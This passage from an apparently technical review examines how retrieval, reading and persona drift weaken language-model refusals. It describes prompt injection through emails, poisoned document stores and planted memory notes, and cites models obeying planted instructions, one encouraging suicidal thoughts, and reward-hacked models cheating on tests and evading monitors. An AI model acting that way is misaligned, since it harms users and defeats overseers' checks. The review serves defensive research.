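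Users can't unlock the answers by typing the marker into a question. The model refused 89% of hazardous questions that contained the marker and 86% of those that didn't, because it had learned to respond to the marker only at the start of its own answer. A provider could have its software write the marker there for approved users. But all the knowledge is still in the weights, so the protection depends on the model behaving as trained.

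### If someone steals the weights

The fine-tuning attack on GRAM started from a model whose modules had already been removed. A thief who copies the complete model also gets the modules and can leave them switched on. Selective gradient masking has the same weakness if the thief takes the version from before the deletion. Both methods protect a stolen or published copy only if the hazardous part isn't in it. The provider could store the modules separately, under tighter security, but would have to load them onto its servers whenever an approved user needed them.

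Token Inoculation gives no protection against someone who runs the model on their own computer, because they control the software and can write the marker before every answer. Lee and colleagues exclude this attacker from their design and suggest combining the method with other defences before releasing a model's weights.

If the model is well filtered and relies on retrieval for hazardous knowledge, its stolen weights contain little of that knowledge, and the thief also has to break into the document store. But a stolen store is dangerous by itself because anyone can read it or use it with another model, while a stolen module is of little use without the core it was trained with. These arguments are based on how the systems work. Neither Roland and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues tested theft of a complete model.

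### Modules compared with documents

The experiments on GRAM compare it with filtering, adapters and unlearning, but not with retrieval. Most direct comparisons between modules and retrieval come from research on making models more accurate or efficient, and they use harmless text.

| | Modules | Retrieval | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | Similar | Similar | Measured for adapters |
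| Depth of skill | Probably better | Limited by what the documents explain | Argued, with indirect evidence |
| Updating | Needs more training | Replace a document | Measured for retrieval, argued for modules |
| Speed | Probably faster | Slower | Measured for knowledge in weights |
| Auditing | Hard to inspect | Readable documents and logs | Argued |
| Stolen weights | May include the hazardous subject | Little of it, if filtering worked | Argued |
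| Hazardous text in training | Yes | No | True by design |

*LoRA-Augmented Generation (LAG) for Knowledge-Intensive Language Tasks* (2025) compared ways of using adapters against ordinary retrieval on questions that a document can answer. The best method varied by task, and none was significantly better overall. *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) warns that a common word-overlap score used in such comparisons depends heavily on answer length. Small reported advantages for either approach may therefore mean little.

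The case for modules is stronger for skills, which may resemble the grammars that Ghosh and colleagues' models learned better by training than by reading. In *Training Plug-and-Play Knowledge Modules with Deep Context Distillation*, Caccia, Ansell and colleagues (2025) note that retrieval can miss information spread across a whole document. They train an adapter for each document to imitate a model that has the document in its context, and report that adapters and retrieval work well together. An approved virologist might similarly get both a module for general competence in the field and a document with the exact protocol.

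Retrieval is easier to update, as Lewis and colleagues showed by replacing their index. Correcting a GRAM module would need more training, and a new hazardous subject might need a new module that the original training run hadn't provided for. Adapters are easier to add than GRAM modules because the core model stays frozen.

Removing a single source can be easier. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) trained a model with one billion weights on about six million Wikipedia articles. In each layer, each article had its own combination of 100 neurons from a shared pool of 8,000, plus 500 that were always on. Switching off an article's combination removed most facts found only in that article, but kept those that other articles also stated. This is close to deleting one document from an index, and here too the model could still infer some missing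 facts from other articles.

Knowledge in the weights is also quicker to use. *RING* (2026) trained a collection of 170,000 documents into a model, which then began its answers 3 to 19 times faster than the retrieval systems in the comparison. But a system with a large library of modules has to search for the relevant ones. One system timed in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) finds the three most relevant adapters for each question, merges them and activates the result. *Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a similar hybrid that searches for a document and then loads its adapter instead of its text. GRAM avoids the search because the user's permissions determine which modules are on.

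Retrieval is also easier to audit, because the documents and logs are readable. A log can show that a module was on, but not which of its facts the model used. An auditor could inspect the module's training text, but would still have to test what the model had learned from it.

### Modules for bad behaviour

Every modular design puts hazardous text into the training run. This is acceptable for knowledge that people could misuse, if the deletion works, but it is riskier for text that might damage the model's values. If a developer trained a GRAM module on stories about treacherous AI, using the settings from the main experiment, the core would also learn from about half of the stories. Training a LoRA adapter on a frozen core keeps the stories out of the core, but they could still affect the model's behaviour whenever the adapter was on.

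However, modules might protect values in a way that retrieval can't, by isolating the cheating that a model learns from flawed rewards. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes a method that routes this learning into an adapter, which the developer removes after training. In one experiment, the model cheated with trivial tests in up to 38% of its attempts before the removal, and cheating of all kinds fell almost to zero afterwards.

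The study also tested penalising the cheating a monitor could detect and, separately, leaving those attempts out of training. Both methods reduced detectable cheating, but the models still learned cheats that the monitor missed. Routing reduced both kinds of cheating, and the models still improved at the intended task. Much of this evidence comes from a 135-million-weight model in six toy environments, so these results are early.

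## Do retrieved documents make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests?

A provider that keeps hazardous documents in a gated store still needs the model to refuse some requests, because attackers steal accounts and anyone can paste text into a prompt. Developers have mostly trained refusals on questions that arrive without documents, so a model that reliably refuses in an ordinary chat may behave differently when its context contains material on the subject. Several research teams have tested this with ordinary documents rather than ones planted to mislead or instruct the model.

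### Unsafe answers from harmless documents

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, found that retrieval made most of the eleven models they tested less safe, even though the documents came from a clean source, Wikipedia. They asked each model 5,592 harmful questions, first without documents and then with the five best-matching Wikipedia paragraphs. Another model, Llama Guard 2, judged whether each response was unsafe. With retrieval, the share of unsafe responses from Llama-3-8B rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and the number of harm categories they covered rose from seven to all 16.

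Harmful documents account for only a small part of this. In 94.7% of cases, none of the five paragraphs contained a harmful answer to the question. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses from six of the models.

| Model | No documents | Harmless documents | At least one harmful document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 |
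| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |
| Zephyr-7B | 38.5 | 36.7 | 76.9 |

Harmful documents had a larger effect than harmless ones, but they were so rare that Llama-3-8B gave 82% of its unsafe responses after reading harmless documents. The researchers counted a paragraph as harmful only if two judging models agreed, so some paragraphs in the harmless group may have been useful to an attacker.

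An and colleagues read a sample of these responses and found two patterns. Sometimes the model used harmless information for a harmful purpose, such as using a document about police tracking vehicles by GPS to give advice on evading pursuit. In other cases it added harmful details from its own weights, despite instructions to use only the documents. It had withheld the same details when it had no documents.

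Three models in the table were exceptions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly changed when the documents were harmless. Zephyr, whose developers had removed its safety training, was already so unsafe that retrieval made little difference. Gemma-7B appeared safe because it was bad at using documents. It refused 22% of harmless questions whose answers were in the documents it was given.

Retrieval also made one kind of attack less effective. The researchers used software to find strings of text that would jailbreak Llama-3-8B without documents, and most of these stopped working once documents were present. A provider therefore can't assume that a safety test without retrieval, whether it uses plain questions or jailbreaks, predicts how the model will behave with retrieval.

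### Agents that run their own searches

In the simplest form of RAG, software adds documents to every question, whereas an agent decides whether to search and what to search for. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) turned five models into agents with access to Wikipedia or the web. The table shows the percentage of requests each model refused from one set of harmful requests. The safety prompt told the agent to consider ethical and legal concerns before searching and to check its answer afterwards. The last column is for copies of the models with weights edited to suppress refusals.

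| Model | No retrieval | Wikipedia agent | Agent with safety prompt | Refusals edited out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 96 | 68 | 84 | 6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 98 | 86 | 97 | 79 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 98 | 79 | 83 | 75 |
| Mistral-7B | 95 | 81 | 87 | 47 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 96 | 85 | 76 | – |

Every model refused less often as an agent. The safety prompt helped four of the five, but only Llama came close to its original rate. Yu and colleagues write that agents often behave less safely than the edited models, but this was true mainly of requests involving social bias. On harmful requests, the edited models usually refused least.

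In another experiment with Llama-3.2-3B, a single retrieved document caused most of the change. Retrieving ten documents at a time over four rounds of searching made only a small further difference, as did tripling the accuracy of the search. On 250 harmless prompts, the agent's safety score was about the same as the plain model's.

These agents also had different instructions and software from the plain models, so the comparison can't show how much of the change the documents caused. *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) came closer to isolating their effect by comparing agents with simple RAG. On one set of harmful requests, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers 14% of the time without retrieval, 27% as an agent and 51% with simple RAG. The agent probably gave fewer harmful answers than simple RAG because it could choose not to search. Training the agent only to answer factual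 questions more accurately raised its rate to 36%. The 14-billion-weight version was no more harmful as an agent than without retrieval, although simple RAG roughly doubled its rate.

### Four kinds of context

In most of these experiments a search engine chose the documents, so what the model read varied from question to question. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, chose the documents themselves and asked every question under four conditions:

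- no documents;
- one document containing all or part of the answer;
- documents on the topic, usually three, without the answer;
- random documents, usually three, on harmless subjects such as birds and climate change.

The researchers used a Claude model to find specific information in Wikipedia articles that someone could misuse and write questions about it. This produced 987 questions, and the experiments used 346 of them, balanced across 20 categories such as fraud, cyberattacks, explosives and self-harm, with no more than 20 questions in each. The researchers tested five open models with between 7 and 14 billion weights. They instructed the models to use only the documents when there were any, and to use their own knowledge otherwise.

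The table shows the percentage of harmful questions that each model answered correctly. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one specific item or workable method from the reference answer.

| Model | No documents | Document with the answer | Documents on the topic | Random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
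| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

Every model gave far more correct answers when it had a document containing the answer, but some still withheld answers to harmful questions. With the answer supplied, all five models answered 82% to 92% of harmless questions correctly, so Llama and Phi could have answered many more of the harmful questions than they did. Ministral and Qwen answered about as many harmful questions as harmless ones.

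Of the five models, Phi was the most accurate on harmless questions and the least accurate on harmful ones. Indira Saravanan and Fraser had expected the models that were best at using documents to be the least safe, since they would be best at finding the harmful answer. With so few models, the result could easily be chance, but it gives some hope that a model can use documents well and still refuse harmful requests.

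### Correct, harmful and refused

A model that fails to answer hasn't necessarily refused, so the last two columns of the table are less reassuring than they look. For the same reason, the benchmark measures accuracy, harmfulness and refusal separately.

Accuracy measures whether the response contains the information in the reference answer. A response counted as harmful if at least two of three safety classifiers flagged it. Some responses were correct but did not count as harmful. Many of these described historical events or non-violent crimes, and the researchers thought the classifiers should have flagged many of them. Others gave the full answer with a note that it was for educational purposes.

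The three classifiers also gave different rates. One flagged 0.2% of responses about fraud, while the other two flagged 15% and 16%. But all three showed similar differences between the four conditions, so comparisons between conditions are more reliable than any single rate.

A model can respond safely without refusing, as Phi did when it was asked about intercepting network traffic and gave advice on preventing it. A model can also decline for reasons unrelated to safety. When Phi was asked about a method of causing fatal car crashes and had no documents, it refused because the request was harmful. When it was given random documents, it declined because they were about gardening and didn't mention the subject. Both responses are safe, but only the first shows that the model would have withheld the answer if it had found one.

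Refusals for lack of information became more common with documents on the topic, and more common still with random ones. The instruction to use only the documents encourages such refusals. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) found that unhelpful documents can even make models refuse questions whose answers they know. Gemma's fall from 25.7% to 2.0% with random documents is therefore weak evidence that it had become safer.

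A model can lose a fact through unlearning without learning to refuse questions about it. When Lee and colleagues asked unlearned models hazardous questions without answer options, the models refused at most 0.4% of them and mostly gave wrong answers. Some of the wrong answers were still dangerous, and judges found usable hazardous information in 14% of the responses after RMU, compared with 45% for the original model and 7% for the version trained with Token Inoculation.

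### Why models refuse less

The simplest explanation is that the document supplies the answer. The clearest evidence is that, across the four conditions, all five models gave the most harmful responses when the answer was in the context. The answer document was usually the only one, while the other conditions usually had three, so a greater number of documents can't explain the increase. But supplying the answer can't fully explain the results of An and colleagues, where models became less safe even with harmless documents.

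A document on the right topic might also prompt a model to recall harmful details from its weights. RAG-Safety-Bench supports this for one model, Qwen, which was clearly more harmful when given documents that were on topic but didn't contain the answer. Under the same conditions, Gemma, Llama and Ministral were no more harmful than without documents, and Phi was slightly more harmful, though its level was still very low. When asked about spreading a chemical agent, Qwen refused without documents. With documents on the topic, it said that they didn't contain the answer but then described the steps anyway. With random documents, it said that they didn't contain the answer and stopped.

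*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026), a study of retrieval agents, found that even web pages warning against a harmful behaviour can make models more likely to help with it. The harmful details in the answers were often missing from those pages, so here too the models had probably recalled them from their weights.

Across eight open models and many kinds of page, the average harmfulness score was 1.80 without a page, 2.66 with a page on the topic and 1.72 with an unrelated page, on a scale from 1 (safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance). How readily a related page prompts a model to recall harmful information seems to depend heavily on the model. A page on the topic raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 1.97 to 3.45, but Gemma-3-12B's only from 2.02 to 2.46. Half of the models were versions of Qwen, which may explain why the effect looks stronger here than in RAG-Safety-Bench.

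Another possibility is that any long context weakens safety training, because developers do most of that training on short prompts. Both experiments count against this for a few pages of text, but they don't settle it for much longer contexts. In RAG-Safety-Bench, models behaved most safely when given random documents, and in the work by Nawal and colleagues, harmfulness stayed about the same when unrelated pages were added. However, the models given random documents were also told to use nothing else, which gave them an easy reason to decline. A better test of length would add unrelated text while leaving the models free to use their own knowledge.

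Finally, Yu and colleagues suggest that a model given documents may see its task as summarising them rather than judging whether to answer. The instructions alone aren't enough to cause this, since RAG-Safety-Bench used the same instructions with random documents.

An agent may also be more likely to finish a task after starting it with a search. Nawal and colleagues compared models that fetched a page in response to a harmful request with models that already had the same page in context. The average score was 0.22 higher when the models fetched the page themselves, which was about a quarter of the total increase over having no page. This can't be the main reason retrieval makes models less safe, because simple RAG also does so without any decision to search, and Zhan and colleagues often found simple RAG less safe than an agent.

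Together, the controlled comparisons suggest that answers in the documents have a large effect, recall has an effect that varies by model, and having started a search has a smaller effect. These effects may be weaker in the strongest models. Nawal and colleagues found much smaller changes in most of the commercial models they tried. Indira Saravanan and Fraser didn't test commercial models because their questions would have broken the providers' terms of service.

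### Training refusals with documents present

If refusals weaken because models learned to refuse without documents in context, developers can train them to refuse with documents present. Zhan and colleagues gave a model access to search and trained it with reinforcement learning on a mixture of factual questions and harmful requests. The model earned rewards for correct answers to the questions and for safe, helpful responses to the harmful requests. It also received a small reward for each search query that another model judged safe and a small penalty for each one judged unsafe.

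Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 0.2% of one set of requests and 2% of a set of jailbreaks, compared with 36% and 87% for an agent trained only for accuracy. Its accuracy on trivia stayed at 55%. Part of the improvement came from searching less, since the share of harmful requests in the first set that led to a search fell from 69% to 5%. The 3-billion-parameter version improved less and still gave harmful answers to 49% of the jailbreaks.

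Filtering the documents did much less. Removing unsafe documents from the search results of the agent trained for accuracy lowered its rate only from 36% to 35%, and blocking unsafe searches lowered it to 31%. Screening finished answers works better. In tests by Nawal and colleagues, it cut the share of harmful responses from 47% to 5%, but it also blocked 21–25% of acceptable responses.

A gated store complicates this kind of training because an approved virologist and an attacker may send the same query, and a model trained to avoid hazardous searches would refuse both. The developer would have to train the model to answer when the provider's software confirms permission and to refuse when it doesn't, much as Token Inoculation does with its marker. None of these experiments included users with different permissions.

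### A model without the hazardous facts

All these models had ordinary pretraining, so their weights may have held some of the answers they were supposed to withhold. Filtering the pretraining data should remove most of the danger that a related document will prompt a model to recall such answers. A model that never learned how to spread a chemical agent can't recall the method, although it might still work out part of the answer from general science.

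Filtering doesn't help when the document contains the answer. A gated store is designed to provide such documents, and refusals were weakest when the model had them. If an attacker gets past the access check, or pastes in a stolen protocol, the provider has to rely on the model's refusals and on screening its answers.

It is hard to predict whether a filtered model would refuse more or less reliably than an ordinary one after reading a hazardous document. Rathi and Radford trained one model with medical tokens replaced, and it was good at refusing health questions, possibly because the words were unfamiliar. When they masked the medical tokens instead, leaving them visible during training, the model refused slightly less often than the unfiltered one. If refusals depend on unfamiliar words, a document full of such words might cause more refusals, including for the approved virologist. Or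 the document might make the subject familiar enough for the model to answer.

Nobody appears to have tested whether retrieved documents make refusals less likely. Rathi and Radford trained models to refuse but didn't supply documents. O'Brien and colleagues supplied documents in their open-book test, but their models had no instruction tuning, so the test measured whether the models could use a passage, not whether they would refuse.

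Researchers could give a filtered and an unfiltered model the same refusal training, then compare them under the four conditions of RAG-Safety-Bench. If recall from the weights causes much of the harm, the filtered model should be safer than the unfiltered one when the retrieved documents cover the topic but don't contain the answer. If the filtered model is no safer when a document does contain the answer, then filtering does not protect the contents of the document store from misuse.

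## Can text in the context change a model's beliefs, character or orders?

Text in the context can weaken a model's refusals, and it can also change which opinions the model states, how closely it keeps to the character its developer trained, and whose instructions it follows. The proposal assumes that untrusted text does less harm when a model reads it than when a model trains on it. Whether that is true depends on how large these effects are and whether they end when the text is removed.

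### Opinions after a debate or a book

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models the same question before and after giving them something to discuss or read. To measure stated beliefs, they made the models choose whether to support or oppose a statement. To measure behaviour, they set tasks in which each available tool or action implied a position, much as picking a vegan restaurant suggests support for veganism. Another model judged which position each choice reflected.

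In the debates, models from different developers argued for ten rounds about moral dilemmas and about risky requests that one would answer and the other would refuse. In the reading task, models read political texts of up to 80,000 words, then answered survey questions on subjects such as gun control and abortion. The table shows how often their answers and actions changed, in percent.

| Model | Debate, stated belief | Debate, action | Reading, stated belief | Reading, action |
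|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 | 23.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 | 25.6 |

The models' actions changed as well as their stated beliefs, but often by different amounts. In debates, GPT-5's stated beliefs changed more than its actions, but Claude's actions changed more than its stated beliefs. When one model tried to persuade another, stated beliefs changed mostly in the early rounds, while actions kept changing in later ones. Asking a model for its opinion is therefore a poor way to check what it will do.

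Some of the changes counted in GPT-5's 54.7% may have been improvements rather than a loss of its values. Geng and colleagues note that Claude often refused the risky requests and was then more likely to convince the other model that the requests might be harmful.

The rates also count changes in any direction, including those from a model that answers inconsistently. GPT-5 gave conservative answers about 7 percentage points more often after reading conservative texts and about 1 point less often after reading progressive ones. Both figures are well below its 13.5% rate, so a good share of its changed answers must have gone against the text it had just read. Overall, though, reading moved every model's stated beliefs towards the politics of the source.

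Models that did their own research on the web changed less. GPT-5 changed 1.7% of its stated beliefs but 9.9% of its actions. The research software kept short excerpts and summaries instead of whole books, which is closer to what an ordinary retrieval system supplies.

### Evidence or influence?

Retrieval is useful only if what a model reads can change some of its answers. When Lewis and colleagues swapped the index, their system named a different president of Peru, as they intended. A model that cares about patients should recommend a different drug after reading that the first one failed in a trial, because the evidence has changed even though its values haven't. It would be more worrying if a text changed the model's goals, or its answers to questions the text gave no evidence about.

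Geng and colleagues tried to test whether specific information in the reading material caused the changes in answers, using a smaller set of ten political questions. For each question, they blanked out the 200 sentences closest to it in meaning. Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers after reading the conservative texts, with or without those sentences. The researchers conclude that a text's broad framing matters more than its specific information.

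That conclusion is too strong for this result, because the 200 sentences alone also changed 90% of Grok's answers, so either part of the text was enough. The search for similar sentences could also have missed arguments that are relevant to a question but use different words. Blanking out sentences had no consistent effect on DeepSeek, which changed far fewer answers to begin with.

Political questions make it hard to tell whether a model is responding to evidence or only to tone, since evidence alone doesn't decide whether to support gun control. A better test would give the model strong and weak arguments for the same conclusion. The strong arguments should change its answers more than the weak ones if it is responding to evidence, and by about the same amount if it is responding only to tone.

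### Drifting out of character

Post-training teaches a model to play a particular character, the helpful and harmless assistant. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this character in the internal activity of three open models with between 27 and 70 billion weights. They told each model to play 275 other roles, such as a consultant, a bard or a ghost, and had it answer the same 240 questions in each role. They averaged the model's activity for each role, and did the same for its ordinary answers as the assistant. The difference gives a direction:

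Assistant Axis = average activity as the assistant − average activity across the other roles

The researchers could then measure how far any answer lay along this direction. Roles such as consultant and analyst lay near the assistant, while roles such as bard and ghost lay far from it.

Next they had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to the assistant character when helping with coding and writing. They drifted away from it when a user talked through emotional problems, as in therapy, or pressed them about their own nature. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts.

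Overall, models were more likely to answer a harmful question after an exchange that had moved them away from the assistant persona, and those still near it very rarely did so. But a model far from the assistant isn't necessarily dangerous. The angel and demon personas were about equally far away, yet a model playing the demon gave more harmful answers.

To limit the drift, Lu and colleagues used activation capping, which corrects the model's activity while it writes:

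new activity = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here h is the activity in one layer, v is the Assistant Axis, and τ is the lowest allowed value of h · v. The correction raises h · v to τ if it falls below τ, and otherwise changes nothing. Applying this correction to several layers of Qwen and Llama cut harmful answers to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60%, without lowering the models' combined scores on four tests of ability. A provider that runs its own model could use the method, but anyone running an open-weights model could leave it out.

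All of these effects came from conversation, so they don't show what a retrieved document would do. Fiction may be a particular risk. *Many Are My Names* (2026) found signs that the internal features that separate the assistant from a role-played character partly overlap with those that separate it from a storyteller. But this evidence comes from adjusting the features directly, and a model may read a story about a treacherous AI without adopting that character.

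### Long sessions with newer models

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, tested newer models using 57 real working sessions with coding agents. They copied a session at various points, asked the copy a few unrelated questions, and then discarded it so that the questions couldn't affect the original session. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler of the same length. When asked about its favourite programming language, a model might reply after filler that it had no preferences, but might name Python after a long session.

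A judging model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to the manner of a standard assistant. In the main session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower than they did after filler. The drop was usually present at the first measurement and did not build up steadily.

In a September 2026 extension, Claude Opus 5 dropped by 1.2 points, GPT-6 hardly changed, and Claude Fable 5.1 was in between, so newer models aren't uniformly steadier. The size of the effect is uncertain, because five judging models disagreed even on whether the average shift across all 57 sessions was towards or away from the assistant.

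Ding and colleagues also measured a milder change than Lu and colleagues did. A model that admits to liking Python has changed its manner, but the test doesn't show that it has become less honest or more willing to cause harm. This difference may be why coding sessions produced a shift in Ding and colleagues' test but almost none along the Assistant Axis.

A reminder of about 78 tokens brought nearly all the models back to their usual manner. It included a statement that the model was an AI without preferences, which nearly gave the model the answer to the test. A similar exchange that didn't mention the model's identity restored compliance with formatting instructions equally well, so the reminder may work as a general prompt to follow instructions.

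### Instructions hidden in documents

Changing a model's opinions or manner takes a lot of text, but a single sentence can redirect what it does. In prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in material that a model will read during a task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of an email with a hidden instruction to forward a month of internal messages to an outside address. An attacker can send the same email to a thousand people. When one of them asks an agent to summarise their inbox, the agent reads the email and, if the attack works, forwards the messages as though the user had requested it.

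Text in the context can give a model new orders because the model receives everything in its context as one stream of text. Ordinary software keeps its commands separate from the data it processes, but a language model has to use wording and position to work out which sentences are instructions, and an attacker can imitate both.

Poisoning a document store exploits the same weakness indirectly. The attacker has to get a document into the store, perhaps by editing a public page that the provider copies. The document also has to match questions users are likely to ask, or the search will never select it. It can carry a hidden instruction or a false claim. Indira Saravanan and Fraser note that attackers can also use a retrieval system to extract private documents.

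If a model can read both untrusted text and a gated store of hazardous protocols in the same session, a planted document could contain an instruction to copy a protocol into an outgoing message, and the model might follow it. A provider would be safer keeping the two stores in separate sessions.

### Separating data from instructions

One defence is to train models to rank instructions by source. The developer's instructions come before the user's, and a retrieved document has no authority of its own. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training against an automated attacker that repeatedly searches for ways to get around this ranking. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra resisted 99.99% of attempts by users to override higher-ranked instructions and 99.79% of attacks hidden in third-party content.

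Software can also mark retrieved text to show the model where it begins and ends. Microsoft calls its version spotlighting, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. But marking the text doesn't guarantee that the model will treat it differently. The security company Reco planted a fake routing note in a customer record, with an instruction to look up an unrelated company's deals. Claude Fable 5 ran the search, even though it had been instructed to treat records as data and never to follow instructions in them.

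The distinction is even harder to draw in laboratory protocols, because they consist almost entirely of instructions. The model has to pass these on to the virologist while ignoring any sentence addressed to the model.

A stricter design uses one model to read the untrusted document and a separate program or model, which never sees the document, to decide what to do. The reading model has no tools and can only return an answer in a fixed form, such as a date or a choice from a list. A hidden instruction to send an email then has no effect, because the model that reads it can't send anything. Microsoft's FIDES takes a related approach by controlling where information may flow, and PYMNTS describes it as a way to rule out such attacks by design.

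This design works best for narrow answers. If the acting model needs a full summary in free text, the summary can contain an instruction. The design also doesn't prevent false claims, since a poisoned document can supply the wrong temperature for a culture in the expected format.

### How often attacks succeed

The security company Gray Swan maintains a benchmark of attacks from public competitions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government AI institutes, described one of these competitions. On the benchmark in September 2026, an attacker with 15 tries succeeded 1.0% of the time against Claude Fable 5.1 and 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra. The rate for the previous OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 27.0%, and Anthropic reports rates between 24% and 53% for most models from other developers. The companies used slightly different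 sets of attacks and safeguards, so small differences mean little.

The results also depend on which attacks the benchmark includes. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reported a rate of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 on an earlier version of the benchmark. The same model's rate was 4.8% on the September version, which included many new attacks.

Attackers who adapt to their target succeed much more often than those who use a fixed list of attacks. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded against Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's other tests. The extra safeguards look for hidden instructions in what the model reads and, in the browser test, also block risky actions.

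| Test | Without extra safeguards | With extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Browser, attacks developed on an older model | 2.64 | 0 |
| Operating a computer, adaptive attacker | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Coding, adaptive attacker | 9.26 | 2.05 |
| Coding, stronger adaptive attacker | 56.87 | 12.80 |

Even with the safeguards on, the stronger attacker succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 coding scenarios. It had practised on those same scenarios and had 200 tries at each, which few real attackers would get. All of its successes came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which takes over when a filter detects sensitive cybersecurity material. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, though those requests may have been easier to handle, since the filter had let them through. The result still matters to a provider of hazardous documents, because its documents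 are the kind that set off such filters.

Models that operate a computer through its screen have quickly become better at resisting prompt injection. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that attackers with 200 tries had a success rate of 78.6% against Claude Opus 4.6 without safeguards. In September, attackers succeeded at least once against Fable 5.1 in two of 14 scenarios. But attacks still succeed against the leading models of every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon, according to *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from PromptArmor, which sells protection against such attacks. OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

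### When the influence outlasts the session

The best argument for keeping untrusted text in the context is that its effects should be temporary, since a new session without it starts from the model's original values. Influence can also fade quickly within a session. Lu and colleagues found that a model's position on the Assistant Axis depended mainly on the user's latest message and much less on its previous position. Values learned from training text, by contrast, can survive a lot of later training.

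Context is also easier to examine. An operator can remove a document and run the model again to see whether its answer changes. Using Ding and colleagues' copying method, an operator could also routinely copy a live session and ask the copy a few test questions. Reading the context helps less when a session runs to thousands of steps, and if Geng and colleagues are right about framing, there may be no particular passage to find.

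Some consequences outlast the session, such as a sent email or a deleted file. Some sessions also run for a long time. OpenAI now offers always-on agents, called dots, that run on GPT-6 Astra. When a session outgrows the context window, software usually replaces the older text with a summary. Ding and colleagues examined 169 such replacements and found almost no change in how far the models had drifted.

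Persistent memory can carry a planted instruction more directly from one session to the next. Suppose an agent reads a planted page and writes in its notes that finished reports should always go to a certain address. The next session starts with that note in the context, where it looks like the agent's own earlier decision. Deleting the planted page doesn't remove the note. The provider could record which documents the agent had read before it wrote each note, and give notes written after reading untrusted text no more authority than the text itself.

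Agents can also leave text for one another. OpenAI tested models with a simulated message board containing instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra followed them in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the 52% rate is a poor guide to how often it would happen in ordinary use, but the improvement from Sol to Astra is large.

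These studies don't measure how much milder reading is than training, because none of the experiments on beliefs or character trained one copy of a model on a text and gave the same text to another copy to read. Geng and colleagues also tested beliefs immediately after the reading and didn't check how long the changes lasted. The case for reading over training is still strong for a short session in which the model has no memory and no power to act. It is weaker for an agent that keeps notes for months, and even weaker if the provider later trains a model on those notes.

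## Does knowledge supplied in context find its way back into the weights?

Knowledge supplied in context can enter the weights if a developer later trains the model on what it wrote after reading the material. Developers often train agents on transcripts of earlier sessions, which include every search, retrieved passage and answer. The training data can then contain the model's paraphrase of a document that a filter removed from pretraining.

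### One transcript, word by word

Suppose the virologist's cultures keep dying, and her agent retrieves a restricted protocol (invented for this example) in which the virus is grown at 31 °C. The agent compares the protocol with her notes and tells her to lower her incubator to 31 °C. She rates the answer as helpful, and the provider adds the transcript to the next round of training.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, gives the usual rule for such transcripts, which is to train on the tokens the model generated and mask those that a tool or a search produced. As in the lookup models, a mask of 0 means a token doesn't count towards the loss.

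| Part of the transcript | Written by | Mentions 31 °C | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her question | User | No | 0 |
| Plan to check the protocol | Model | No | 1 |
| Search query | Model | No | 1 |
| Retrieved passage | Document store | Yes | 0 |
| Comparison with her notes | Model | Yes | 1 |
| Answer | Model | Yes | 1 |

The mask covers only one of the three mentions. How much the other two teach depends on what else is in the context during training. In ordinary fine-tuning, each token raises its own score in proportion to

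push = mask × (1 − p)

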